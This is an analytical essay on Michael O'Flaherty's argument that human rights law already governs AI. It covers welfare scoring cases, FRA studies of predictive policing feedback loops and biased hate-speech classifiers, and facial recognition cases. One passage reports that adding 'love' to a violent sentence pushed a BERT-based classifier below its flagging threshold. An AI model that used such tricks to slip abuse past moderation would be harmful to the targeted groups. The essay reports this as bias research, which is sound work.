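# Michael O'Flaherty on artificial intelligence and human rights

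## O'Flaherty's career and the argument that human rights law already governs AI

Michael O'Flaherty, born in Galway in 1959, is an Irish human rights lawyer. Since April 2024 he has been Commissioner for Human Rights at the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Before that he directed the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in Vienna ("the Agency"). In both posts he has argued that human rights law already applies to artificial intelligence, so governments do not have to regulate it from scratch, and that new AI rules should fill the gaps in that law.

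### Career and offices

O'Flaherty worked for the United Nations for most of the decade from 1993, and set up its first human rights field office in Bosnia and Herzegovina. From 2004 to 2012 he sat on the UN Human Rights Committee, whose elected experts monitor how states comply with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2011 the Committee adopted General Comment 34, its official interpretation of the right to free expression. O'Flaherty was the comment's principal drafter, according to the CV that the Council of Europe (2023) published when he stood for his present post. ISHR's *Human Rights Committee adopts General Comment 34 on freedom of expression* lists him as its rapporteur, the member who prepares a text and guides it through the Committee. The Committee's minutes show him presenting a new paragraph on the internet and mobile phones.

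He was also Chief Commissioner of the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission (2011 to 2013) and, according to the Council of Europe's *Biography*, held human rights chairs at Nottingham and Galway. He ran the Agency from 2015 until December 2023. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly elected him Commissioner in January 2024 for a single six-year term.

Neither of his last two offices can issue binding orders. The Agency collects data, runs surveys and advises EU institutions and member states. *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights* (Molnar, 2026) describes it as an expert body with no power to enforce rights or decide complaints. Its founding regulation bars it from judging whether an EU act is legal or whether a member state has broken EU law. It may give an opinion on whether a proposed EU law respects fundamental rights, but only if an EU institution asks for one.

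The Commissioner visits member states, reports on what he finds and writes to governments. The Council of Europe's *Draft Resolution (99) 50* (1999), the text put to ministers when they created the office, makes the office "non-judicial" and rules out individual complaints. But the Commissioner has a right to intervene as a third party before the European Court of Human Rights, according to the Council of Europe's account of the mandate. Judges and regulators are therefore mostly responsible for enforcing the law that O'Flaherty says already governs AI.

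### The law he relies on

The two documents that matter most are the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The Charter lists the rights that EU law protects ("fundamental rights" is the EU's name for human rights), including data protection, non-discrimination and access to social security. It binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law. The Convention, a 1950 treaty, binds all 46 states of the Council of Europe. People who think a state has violated their Convention rights go first to the national courts, which in most countries can apply the Convention themselves. They can then go to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state.

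A few rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions. A state may limit most others if it passes a test of necessity and proportionality, which requires that the limit have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and restrict the right no more than that aim requires. Suppose a town suspects that some people who claim a housing benefit for single tenants secretly live with a partner. The town will probably pass the test if a statute lets officials ask for documents wherever two public records contradict each other. It will probably fail if it reads five years of bank statements from every tenant, because a much milder measure would serve the same legitimate aim.

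In *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a speech he gave in Dublin in September 2023, O'Flaherty pointed to this flexibility, saying that human rights law is "rarely about absolutes". This matters for AI because a body of law that could only permit or ban a technology would be of little use in governing it.

### From five dangers to a duty on states

The Dublin speech contains most of the argument. O'Flaherty gave an updated version at the Irish embassy in Paris in January 2025, which the Council of Europe published as *Human rights oversight of artificial intelligence*, and a more concise one to a conference of parliamentarians in London that December.

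O'Flaherty begins with the harms of AI, and complains that discussion of AI and rights has focused too narrowly on privacy. In Dublin and Paris he named the same five dangers. First, AI systems discriminate because they learn from data full of prejudice and mistakes. Second, private companies, driven largely by efficiency and profit, own a technology that affects everyone's life. Third, AI makes the state more powerful, which in the wrong hands means repression. Fourth, people hand decisions over to machines. His main example is autonomous weapons, and he returned to military AI in November 2026 in the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026). Fifth, AI weakens social solidarity, because people increasingly deal with machines instead of people.

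In the London speech, O'Flaherty (2025) expanded the list to include disinformation, the electricity and water that data centres consume, the labour market and human identity. He concluded that AI affects dignity and well-being, "and therefore" human rights.

That "therefore" is too quick, because many things damage well-being without violating anyone's rights. His fifth danger is a good example, since it is unclear which article of the Convention a society breaches when its members talk to machines more than to each other. O'Flaherty concedes that this danger is "harder to pin down". Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, explains part of the difficulty in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to society as a whole, and argues that legal remedies designed for the first often fit the second badly. Her proposals, drawn from environmental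 law, include rights to information and access to justice for people who cannot show that AI has injured them personally.

But rights law can stretch further than this objection suggests. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change, which is among the most diffuse of harms. The court let the association sue, but not the individual women who had applied alongside it. It may not extend rights law to social solidarity in the same way, but the ruling weakens the objection that this harm is not named in any right.

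O'Flaherty then argues that if AI threatens rights, states have a binding legal obligation to protect people from it. In Dublin he said of the whole system that "it is all binding". This is slightly overstated, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which he was celebrating at the time, is not itself a treaty. He is right about the Convention and the UN covenants.

Human rights treaties bind states, but companies build most AI. Someone rejected by a private firm's hiring software cannot sue the firm in the European Court of Human Rights. The standard reply is that states also have a duty to protect people from each other. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him, and the court found against Romania because its courts had failed to protect his private life. The Convention therefore applies to companies indirectly,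 but the process can be slow. The employee lost his job in 2007 and won his case ten years later. Data protection law binds companies directly and works faster, but it covers only part of what O'Flaherty worries about. In the Paris speech, he said that even the new European AI rules deal with the private sector only partially.

### No legal vacuum: the test of welfare algorithms

O'Flaherty's central claim is that existing law applies to AI without having to be extended. In Dublin he borrowed a phrase common at the UN, that human rights apply "as much online as offline". In London he said that AI is not in a "legal terra nullius", a place without law, and listed what already covers it: the Convention and other human rights treaties, their national counterparts, the EU's data protection regulation, consumer law, and sector-specific rules.

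He had helped to apply the same reasoning to the internet. The Covenant that protects free expression dates from 1966, but the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 34* applies it to "electronic and internet-based modes of expression" without a new treaty.

Still, a law can apply without changing anything in practice. Welfare fraud detection is a fair test of whether human rights law affects the use of AI, because the state runs these systems itself and the objection about private companies does not apply.

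The clearest success for his view came in the Netherlands. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", let Dutch public bodies pool data on matters such as work, tax, housing, debts and benefits, and used a risk model to flag people for fraud investigation. Civil society organisations sued in 2018 over the 2014 legislation behind it, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck that legislation down under Article 8 of the Convention, the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but objected that the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people it scored nor the court could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. They therefore found that the law did not strike a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion into private life. The government did not appeal.

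A court thus stopped an algorithmic system four years before the EU had an AI law, by applying a treaty from 1950. The case also partly answers the complaint that courts act only after harm is done, because the claimants challenged the legislation itself and did not first have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused someone. The legislation had already been in force for six years, though.

The law protected people far less well in another Dutch case, the childcare benefits scandal. For years the tax authority accused parents of fraud, often over small errors in their paperwork, and demanded that they repay all their childcare benefit. Many fell into severe debt. Speaking in Dublin, O'Flaherty said the bias in the case ran "massively" against ethnic minorities and stemmed from the faulty application of an algorithm. The risk model used nationality as one of its indicators. In 2020 the Dutch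 data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

However, his summary leaves out facts that are awkward for his argument. The algorithm helped choose whom to check, but families were ruined by the rule that a small mistake could forfeit the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld that rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the legislature, the administration and the courts had all failed these parents, and the government resigned the next month. The Convention, the Charter and data protection law applied throughout, but the judges responsible for weighing a penalty against its purpose did not do so, and no AI rule would have fixed that.

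The French case is still less settled. The family benefits agency, CNAF, scores recipients on the estimated risk of irregularities in their files and uses the scores to choose whom to check. It has done so since 2010, according to an amendment tabled by members of the Assemblée nationale. In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an account by one of the claimants, reports that more than 13 million scores are calculated each month from the data of over 32 million people. Low income, unemployment and receipt of disability benefits all raise a score. The complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, follows the Convention test almost point by point. It argues that the system has no legal basis, is unnecessary and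 disproportionate, and discriminates both directly and indirectly.

O'Flaherty cited this case in Paris, but his description was slightly inaccurate. He spoke of algorithms "wrongly discontinuing" benefits, whereas the complaint concerns a score that triggers checks. He also offered the case as proof that AI affects many more rights than privacy and non-discrimination, since welfare involves social and economic rights. That fairly describes what is at stake for the claimants, but they are suing on the grounds of data protection and non-discrimination, the "narrow band" that he wants people to look beyond. The Hague court relied only on the right to private life. These cases suggest that other human rights play a rather small part in court.

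The lawsuit may have had effects before any judgment. In October 2025, France's human rights ombudsman sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed serious discrimination. In notes released by Cnaf (2025), the agency's ethics committee described a high risk of litigation across Europe over such targeting models and warned that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid. In January 2026 the agency introduced a new model and published its source code, after earlier refusing to release the code of the system then in use. Cnaf says it left out the most sensitive or contestable variables. It attributes the redesign to regulatory changes and a reform of how benefits are calculated, so the change can't be credited to the lawsuit alone. The claimants were still waiting for a hearing when the new model was introduced, fifteen months after the filing and about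 sixteen years after the scoring began.

These delays support O'Flaherty's last premise, that existing law "was not going to be enough". He wants "targeted filling of the gaps", and the French and SyRI cases show one such gap. People cannot challenge a score when they do not know that it exists or how the agency calculates it, and in both countries the state withheld this information for as long as it could. A duty to test systems and disclose how they work before anyone uses them would address the cause of the delay. He regards the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI as attempts to fill such gaps.

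The argument that human rights law already governs AI has practical value, even though that law is slow. The Hague court could rule in 2020 without waiting for a legislature, and a state remains bound by the Convention even if its parliament delays or weakens its AI rules.

### Why rights and not ethics

O'Flaherty also criticises the language of "AI ethics", which he thinks has dominated the debate. In Dublin he called ethics "inherently subjective", because people can differ about what is right, and said this makes it "malleable", so whoever invokes it can steer it towards the outcome they want. In Paris he suggested that ethics dominates the debate because it is malleable. In his view, human rights offer a "far more sturdy" basis, backed by treaties that bind states and by courts and monitoring bodies. He says in both speeches that he wants to put rights at the centre without displacing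 ethics.

O'Flaherty's argument combines two claims. The first, that rights are enforceable and ethical principles are not, is true and a strong argument. A company that breaks its own ethics charter answers to nobody, while the Dutch state had to give up SyRI. The second, that rights are objective and ethics subjective, is hard to defend. In Dublin he spoke of a "sturdy infrastructure"; by Paris it had become a "sturdy objective infrastructure". Disagreement about ethics does not show that ethics is mere opinion, and judges often disagree about rights too. Proportionality requires a judgement about whether an intrusion is worth its benefits, which no statute can settle in advance. O'Flaherty himself said that during the Covid pandemic states used the power to limit rights "sometimes for good and sometimes maybe a bit too enthusiastically", though they were working with the same test he recommends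 for AI.

The test requires the state to name its aim and defend its means, and it requires a court to publish reasons that a higher court can overturn. The Hague judges' decision on SyRI was debatable, but they made it publicly and the government was free to contest it. This discipline is a better defence of rights than objectivity, and O'Flaherty could adopt it without giving anything up.

The philosopher John Tasioulas, who has directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, sees the purpose of ethics differently. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he takes ethics to cover both what makes a life go well and what people owe one another. He stresses that there are many values, that how people reach a decision matters as well as what they decide, and that taking part in collective life is itself a good. Much of this lies outside any list of rights. O'Flaherty's worry about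 people who deal only with machines fits this view of ethics more naturally than it fits the Convention, which suggests that he needs ethics more than he acknowledges in his speeches. That does not mean ethics should take the lead in writing law, because an account of the good life can help a legislature decide what to care about without giving a benefit claimant anything to plead in court.

Smuha comes closer to his position. In *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2020), she rejects the charges that human rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract to guide AI policy. She criticizes supporters of the approach, arguing that calling for it achieves little unless somebody works out how each right applies to AI, writes more specific rules where the rights are too general, and strengthens enforcement.

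O'Flaherty has admitted much the same. In Dublin, he said that one important reason human rights had been so peripheral to the debate on AI was that "we have failed to show, in concrete measures", how the standards apply. He said human rights bodies had been "great on the rhetoric" but less good at detailed guidance, a problem that had occupied the Agency for seven years. In Paris sixteen months later, he dropped the "we" and described the failure as "a lack of understanding or at least of clarity".

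## What the Agency's studies found about error and discrimination

The Agency, usually known as FRA, started to fill the gap in detailed guidance in 2018. That May, its *#BigData* (2018) set out how decisions based on data can discriminate, and a shorter version, *In Brief* (2018), listed checking data quality among the first steps towards fairer algorithms. *Data Quality and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) warned that incomplete or biased data lead to bad decisions, and asked developers to disclose what data they use. FRA's later studies used interviews and experiments.

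### Biased data, wrong data and proxies

Data can be wrong or biased. Wrong data misstate a fact, as when an official registers a child as an adult, an example O'Flaherty gave in Dublin. Correcting the entries fixes such errors but doesn't remove bias, because data can be biased even when every entry is true. If police search one minority more often than everyone else for the same drugs, accurate arrest records can still make that minority look more criminal. Data can also leave people out. A face detector trained mostly on men's faces may fail on women's.

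Deleting the sensitive information doesn't solve the problem either, because other information can stand in for it. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its files but keeps postcodes, and most residents of one postcode belong to a minority. If past borrowers there defaulted more often, the lender's system gives everyone there a lower score, and most of the people refused loans belong to the minority. The postcode is a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact that correlates strongly with a protected trait. FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) gives shoe size as a proxy for gender and names as a proxy for ethnicity.

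The law usually treats this as indirect discrimination, which a defendant can justify by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The person complaining must first produce enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the law sets no fixed statistical threshold for this. Deleting the data on ethnicity makes it hard for the lender or a regulator to find out whether the minority is losing out. The Agency pointed out in 2018 that detecting discrimination may require processing data that privacy law restricts.

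### What organisations told the Agency

FRA's *Getting the Future Right* (2020) asked people who use AI what they knew about error and discrimination. A contractor interviewed 91 officials and company employees in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, along with ten experts from supervisory bodies, civil society and legal practice. The study concentrated on social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. Nearly all the companies used AI in their own operations rather than selling it. The interviews were anonymous, and the questions used a deliberately broad definition of AI. One Dutch official said they had "asked around pretty thoroughly" and found no lawyer who could define the term.

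O'Flaherty said in Dublin that the Agency's research had found organisations' most important motive for adopting AI was to do things faster and more efficiently. He saw nothing wrong with that in itself, but worried about what might be sacrificed for it. The interviews give some support to this worry, because organisations that checked their systems before use looked mainly at technical performance and rarely at effects on rights.

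Everyone interviewed knew about data protection, and most accepted that AI in general could discriminate, but few thought their own system might. Many believed that leaving out gender, age or ethnic origin guaranteed a fair result, which is the mistake the lender makes above. Interviewees knew less about other rights, such as access to justice, especially in companies, and some companies said checking was their clients' job. Public officials stressed that a human reviews decisions, but they seldom explained what the reviewer does or what else they look at. For social benefits, interviewees mentioned only one kind of fully automated decision, and it followed fixed rules.

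Some companies, however, avoided complex methods for certain decisions because they could not have explained the results.

The Agency drew six sets of recommendations from the interviews:

- Lawmakers should consider every right in the Charter when they regulate AI, and rely on evidence about its effects.
- They should consider making impact assessments mandatory before public bodies or companies use a system.
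- Existing watchdogs, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, need more money and technical expertise.
- Governments should encourage organisations to test for discrimination, and fund research on it.
- Data protection authorities should clarify what "automated decision making" and "human review" mean.
- People who challenge a decision should be able to learn how the system reached it.

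Interviews are poor evidence of what an organisation's systems do, though they are good evidence of what its people know. The Agency chose the countries for their variety, and the 91 people who agreed to talk are not a random sample, so the study cannot be used to estimate what share of European organisations neglects rights. Outsiders also cannot check the anonymous accounts. Employees have an obvious reason to believe that their systems don't discriminate, but they gain nothing by failing to describe a test for discrimination. The lack of tests is therefore the study's most credible finding, and it is also a reason to doubt the interviewees' confidence in their own systems.

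The study describes AI before chatbots became common, but its main finding still held when the Agency returned to the subject in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), after O'Flaherty had left. The Agency interviewed developers, users and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, and again found that people thought about privacy and, to some extent, discrimination, but had little idea how to assess effects on other rights.

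### How a police system can learn from itself

For *Bias in Algorithms*, published in December 2022, the Agency commissioned experiments from a team of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir. The first experiment concerned feedback loops, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software sends patrols to a district, the patrols record crime there, and the software sends more patrols because of those records.

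An invented example, much simpler than the Agency's simulation, shows when this goes wrong. Two districts have equal crime, but the first initially gets 60% of patrols and the second gets 40%. Police record crime only where they patrol, so the first district supplies 60% of the records. If each new round of patrols is allocated in proportion to the records, the split stays at 60/40, and the original error doesn't grow but is never corrected. If patrols are instead allocated in proportion to the square of recorded crime, which exaggerates the difference between the districts, the first district's share rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 69%, and in the next round to about 84%.

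Reports from victims change the outcome because they do not depend on where the police are. If these reports make up half of all records and come equally from both districts, the split under the proportional rule moves back towards even.

| First district's share of patrols (invented figures) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols follow records in proportion | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
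| Patrols follow the square of records | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| In proportion, with half the records from victims | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

The proportional rule is stable only because crime is equal. If the first district has 10% more crime and no victims report anything, the ratio of its patrols to the other district's grows by 10% every round. If patrols start evenly split, the first district has about 91% of them after 24 rounds.

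FRA's simulation behaved in much the same way. It used an artificial city with about 200 crimes a month, in which a police visit made a crime five times as likely to be detected. When two districts had equal crime but patrols started out split 20/80, proportional allocation kept the split at 20/80. Naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that estimates from past records where the next crimes will occur, sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks. Even when crime and patrols both started out equal, it ended up sending all patrols to one district. Random noise determined which one, and in ten runs it chose each district five times.

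Differences in reporting could also skew where the system sent patrols. When true crime was nearly equal in the two districts but victims in one reported it more than twice as often as victims in the other, most patrols could go to the district with less crime.

A second simulation divided a city into 25 cells and sent five times as many patrols to the predicted hotspots as to other cells. Its algorithm came from published research co-written by a co-founder of PredPol, an American policing software company. The algorithm is based on earthquake models, on the theory that one crime makes others nearby more likely. Five cells began with more recorded crime than the rest, although actual crime was the same everywhere. After a simulated year, the system predicted even more crime in those five cells and less elsewhere. It exaggerated the hotspots even when the team gave it accurate starting data,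 based on car thefts in Berlin in 2019. The feedback loop can therefore create new bias even after old records are corrected.

This is sound evidence that feedback loops can form easily, but it does not show how often they form in real police forces. FRA says that its system was fully automated, whereas real officers question predictions and use other information. The result also depends on how far patrols determine which crimes are recorded. The Agency notes that owners have a reason to report car theft, which is to claim on their insurance, so the Berlin simulation probably overstates the loop for that crime. The danger should be greater for drug offences, which police mostly find by looking for them.

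The simulation also did not include anyone's ethnicity. It shows police going to the wrong places, which becomes ethnic discrimination if minorities live in the places that get too many or too few patrols. Having too few patrols can violate residents' rights as well, because it leaves them exposed to crime.

The Agency tested some remedies. Limiting extreme predictions helped, and so did higher rates of crime reporting, which depend partly on whether people trust the police. A third technique gives less weight to crimes that police find only because officers are already in the area. The Agency could not check whether commercial systems take such precautions, because their owners keep the details secret.

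### Classifiers that react to single words

The second experiment tested software that detects offensive speech. Because companies would not open their systems to testing, the team built nine models, three each in English, German and Italian. It trained them on social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not, using over 90,000 posts in English, about 42,000 in German and 108,000 in Italian. In each language, the simplest model counted words and ignored their order. The second used word embeddings, which represent words with similar meanings by similar sets of numbers. The third was an adapted version of BERT, a 2018 language model that takes neighbouring words into account.

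The team then wrote thousands of short sentences that differed only in the group they named, such as "I am Muslim" and "I am Buddhist", so any difference in the score had to come from the name of the group. They collected more than 110,000 predictions. The table gives the predicted probability that "I am ..." is offensive, averaged over three models. The German and Italian sentences use masculine forms.

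| Group named | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 18% | 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 23% | 78% |

The models wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless English sentences that mentioned Muslims, 51% of those with the word "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". In Italian the rate was between 66% and 85% for several groups, including Africans, Roma and foreigners. These words appear so often in abusive posts that the models had learned to treat them as abuse. A Jewish or Muslim user who writes about ordinary life could therefore have more posts removed than a Christian one.

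The same tendency caused the models to miss real abuse when it targeted other groups. The most advanced Italian model rated a call to kill all Africans as almost certainly offensive, and the same sentence about Europeans as almost certainly not offensive. In English, the models missed between 11% and 20% of offensive sentences about Muslims, gay people and Jews, but about half of those about most other groups.

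FRA also found signs of bias against African American English. All three English models flagged 5 to 6% of the harmless posts whose wording most resembled the dialect, compared with 3 to 4% of those that least resembled it. This evidence is weaker, because software identifies dialects unreliably in short posts and the team didn't know who had written them. Differences between masculine and feminine words were small on average and changed direction from model to model.

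The even scores in the German column are not reassuring, since poor accuracy can also produce similar scores across groups. One of the three German models classified only 48% of its ordinary test posts correctly, and its results varied widely when the team retrained it.

Even the English models, which were right about 93 to 94% of the time on ordinary posts, fell to between 70% and 76% on the invented sentences. The error rates are therefore specific to these nine models and this unusual test, and are little guide to how many posts a platform wrongly removes. A human moderator may also catch a mistake before it does harm. The experiment does show that a model with a high overall score can still make very unequal errors, and that a developer can find them with little effort by changing one word at a time.

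### The "I hate Jews love" example

O'Flaherty told his Dublin audience that when his colleagues tested the system in this research, it flagged "I hate Jews" but not "I hate Jews love", because the associations of "love" outweighed "I hate".

The published report uses a different sentence, "Kill all Europeans". The English language model gave it a 73% probability of being offensive, but only 45% once the team added the word "love". Adding that word would be enough to evade software that flags everything above 50%. Other researchers had described the trick in 2018.

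The report's own example about Jews runs counter to O'Flaherty's account. The simplest Italian model rated "love all Jews" 73% likely to be offensive, and adding a second "love" lowered the figure only to 69%, because the word for Jews weighed so heavily. This does not refute his account, because it involved a different model in a different language. But it suggests that his example understates the problem, since the word "Jews" could lead a model to rate even a friendly sentence as offensive.

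He also used the example to explain feedback loops, saying that a system can "learn error and then expand the error", but the classifiers did not do this. The team trained them on a fixed set of posts and then tested them, and did not feed any predictions back into the data. The example shows a misleading association between words that was there from the start. A loop could arise if a platform retrained its software on its own past removals, but the Agency did not test that. O'Flaherty's advice to repeat tests over time is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from the policing simulation.

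He also said that moderation in "lesser-used languages" was "largely ineffective". The German and Italian models performed worse than the English ones, but most still classified roughly three quarters or more of ordinary posts correctly. The experiment did not test any smaller languages.

### Removing too little and too much

The Agency's next study, *Online Content Moderation* (2023), appeared shortly before O'Flaherty left Vienna. It examined what platforms leave online, using posts in Bulgarian, German, Italian and Swedish from YouTube, Telegram, Reddit and X. Human coders assessed about 1,500 of the posts and judged 53% hateful. Women were the most frequent target.

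The researchers had searched for keywords linked to groups that often suffer abuse, so that figure does not mean that half of all posts are hateful. Hateful posts can also be legal. The study shows that a great deal of abuse remains after moderation, but it does not show whether the software had judged those posts harmless or never examined them.

Platforms' own statistics can give a more favourable picture. According to FRA, Facebook's software found 96% of the hate speech that the company acted on in early 2022, up from 38% four years earlier, and users reported the rest. The 96% excludes abuse that neither the software nor a user noticed.

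The two studies describe a conflict between rights. Abuse left online can drive its targets out of public debate, while excessive removal restricts free expression, and does so unequally if the software reacts to the word "Muslim". A platform can flag more posts by lowering the score at which its software acts, but it will then also remove more harmless ones. Changing that threshold for everyone can't fix the English models, which were too strict about Muslims and too lenient about most other groups. Human review of every flagged post would help, but Facebook alone acted on more than 15 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2022. Legislators face the same conflict. In 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the main provisions of a law against online hate because they restricted expression more than was necessary and proportionate.

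Current language models interpret whole sentences far better than the 2022 classifiers did, and adding "love" to a threat is much less likely to fool them. But they are still biased. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested eight models that had been trained to avoid prejudice. The models rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly, but reproduced them when they had to pair words with social groups or choose between people. A company therefore won't detect this bias if it only asks its model whether it is prejudiced.

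Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used a method closer to the Agency's in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They ran more than 1.3 million invented sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hate speech, and disagreed more about some groups than others. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the exact error rates are dated, but whether a platform removes a harmless post may still depend on which company's model it uses.

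## Facial recognition, border control and human control over machines

O'Flaherty worries that AI makes states better at arresting and deporting people. These are more serious consequences for someone who is misjudged than having a post deleted by a platform. He doesn't regard a stronger state as bad in itself, "at least if you are in a state that respects democracy". In the Paris speech published by the Council of Europe, he said he dealt with technological repression daily as Commissioner, and gave the misuse of facial recognition as his example. He responds with the principle that humans must control AI systems "throughout their lifecycle".

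### Checking one face and searching a crowd

Facial recognition software reduces a picture of a face to a set of measurements and estimates the likelihood that two sets belong to the same person. Verification compares one face with one picture, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against their passport photo. Identification compares one face with many pictures, and live identification checks every face that cameras detect in a street or station against a watchlist.

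The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Facial recognition technology* (2019), a paper on police use published under O'Flaherty, concentrates on live facial recognition. Britain was then the only EU country whose police had tested it in the field with real watchlists. South Wales Police used it in Cardiff at the 2017 Champions League final, which brought about 310,000 people to the city, and London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Police in Berlin and Nice put only volunteers on their watchlists. The Agency concluded that neither German nor French law provided a legal basis for real use.

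Like a platform that filters posts, the police have to choose the score at which the software acts, trading off false alerts against missed matches. Even a low error rate can produce many false alerts, because almost everyone in a crowd is innocent. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people. The software detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else. It produces nine correct alerts and about 100 wrong ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

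South Wales Police counted 2,470 facial recognition alerts around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. It found that 2,297 were wrong and blamed this partly on poor pictures in its watchlist. The same software does less damage at a passport gate, where a failed match usually means the traveller has to see an officer.

The technology has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the invented crowd would probably produce no false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but they are a reason to keep testing for it.

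Criticism based on false alerts is therefore weaker than it was in 2019. But the Agency had already warned that several of its concerns would remain even if the software never made a mistake. People cannot easily hide their faces or know that a camera is checking them, and a perfect system would also find every dissident on a government's list.

Live facial recognition is justified only if it is necessary and proportionate. A search for a kidnapped child may justify scanning faces at a station for an afternoon, but a search for people with unpaid parking fines does not. The Agency wanted the technology's use to remain exceptional and limited to cases of terrorism and other serious crime, missing people and victims. It found it "difficult to imagine" that scanning demonstrators could ever be necessary and proportionate, since people who fear identification may stay at home.

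The test also requires clear law. In September 2019 a court in Cardiff found South Wales Police's use of the technology lawful. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision the following year, mainly because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where.

### From the Moscow metro to Budapest Pride

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied the Convention to facial recognition. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro about a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €280 at the time) for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration.

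Glukhin said the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him. He couldn't prove it, because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. The government neither confirmed nor denied it. The judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how the police had found him so quickly. Their inference matters because a state could otherwise defeat any such claim by keeping no records.

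The Court found violations of the rights to private life and free expression. It accepted that police may use modern technology against crime and did not condemn facial recognition as such. But it held that using such intrusive measures against Glukhin, a peaceful protester who had endangered nobody, was not necessary in a democratic society. It added that live facial recognition needs the strongest justification. Russia, which the Council of Europe had expelled in 2022 for invading Ukraine, does not comply with the Court's judgments, so the ruling is mainly useful as a precedent for other states. In 2024 Marko Bošnjak, then the Court's president, said the ruling showed the need for proper state regulation of AI, The Irish Times reported.

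On 18 March 2025, less than two years after the judgment, Hungary's parliament passed a law that raised the same problem. The law allows bans on events such as Pride marches in the name of child protection. According to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2025), people who attend a banned event risk a fine of up to €500, and the authorities may use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence.

O'Flaherty wrote to the speaker of the Hungarian parliament six days later and asked its members to reconsider. His office's summary, *Hungary should reconsider the law on assemblies* (Council of Europe), records his "concern" about police powers to identify people at assemblies by facial recognition. He was much harsher about the ban itself. In a speech in Budapest three days before the march, published as *Budapest Pride 30 International Human Rights Conference* (Council of Europe, 2025), he said the case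 against Pride did "not begin to meet" the requirements of legality, necessity and proportionality. The speech did not mention facial recognition. *Glukhin* would have supported a stronger statement on facial recognition, because a law that allows it for every petty offence does not take into account how serious the offence is.

The organisers estimated that between 100,000 and 200,000 people marched anyway. The police announced that they would not pursue participants. The law may still have deterred some people, but nobody can count those who stayed at home because of it. ECNL, a civil liberties organisation, reports in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride events in Budapest and Pécs.

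Prosecutors charged the organisers instead. They sought to fine Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and charged Géza Buzás-Hábel, a teacher who had organised the march in Pécs, with offences that carry up to a year in prison. In the Council of Europe's *Hungary* (2026), a statement of 17 February, O'Flaherty called on the authorities to drop both cases and to amend or repeal the laws behind them. Prosecutors dropped the charges in June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian prosecutors drop Pride related charges* (2026). By then Hungary had a new government, which explains the decision better than O'Flaherty's intervention. A year after the marches, ECNL was still pressing for repeal of the facial recognition law.

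### Databases at the border

At borders the state mostly uses verification, and people generally know that an official is taking their picture. The EU runs or is building six large databases for migration and security, covering areas such as visas, asylum claims and border crossings. The Agency expected five of them to hold facial images. It considered these systems better regulated than police cameras because EU law specifies who may see the data and how good the images must be.

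But an accurate match does not mean the rest of the file is correct. O'Flaherty's example of a child registered as an adult came from the Agency's work on these databases, and he called their level of error "worrying". This mistake can leave a child without a guardian or a place in children's accommodation. The error is in the record rather than the face or fingerprint matching, and accurate matching can make it worse. If the child moves to another country and gives the right age, the system will correctly recognise the child but return the wrong age, which now has the authority of an official record.

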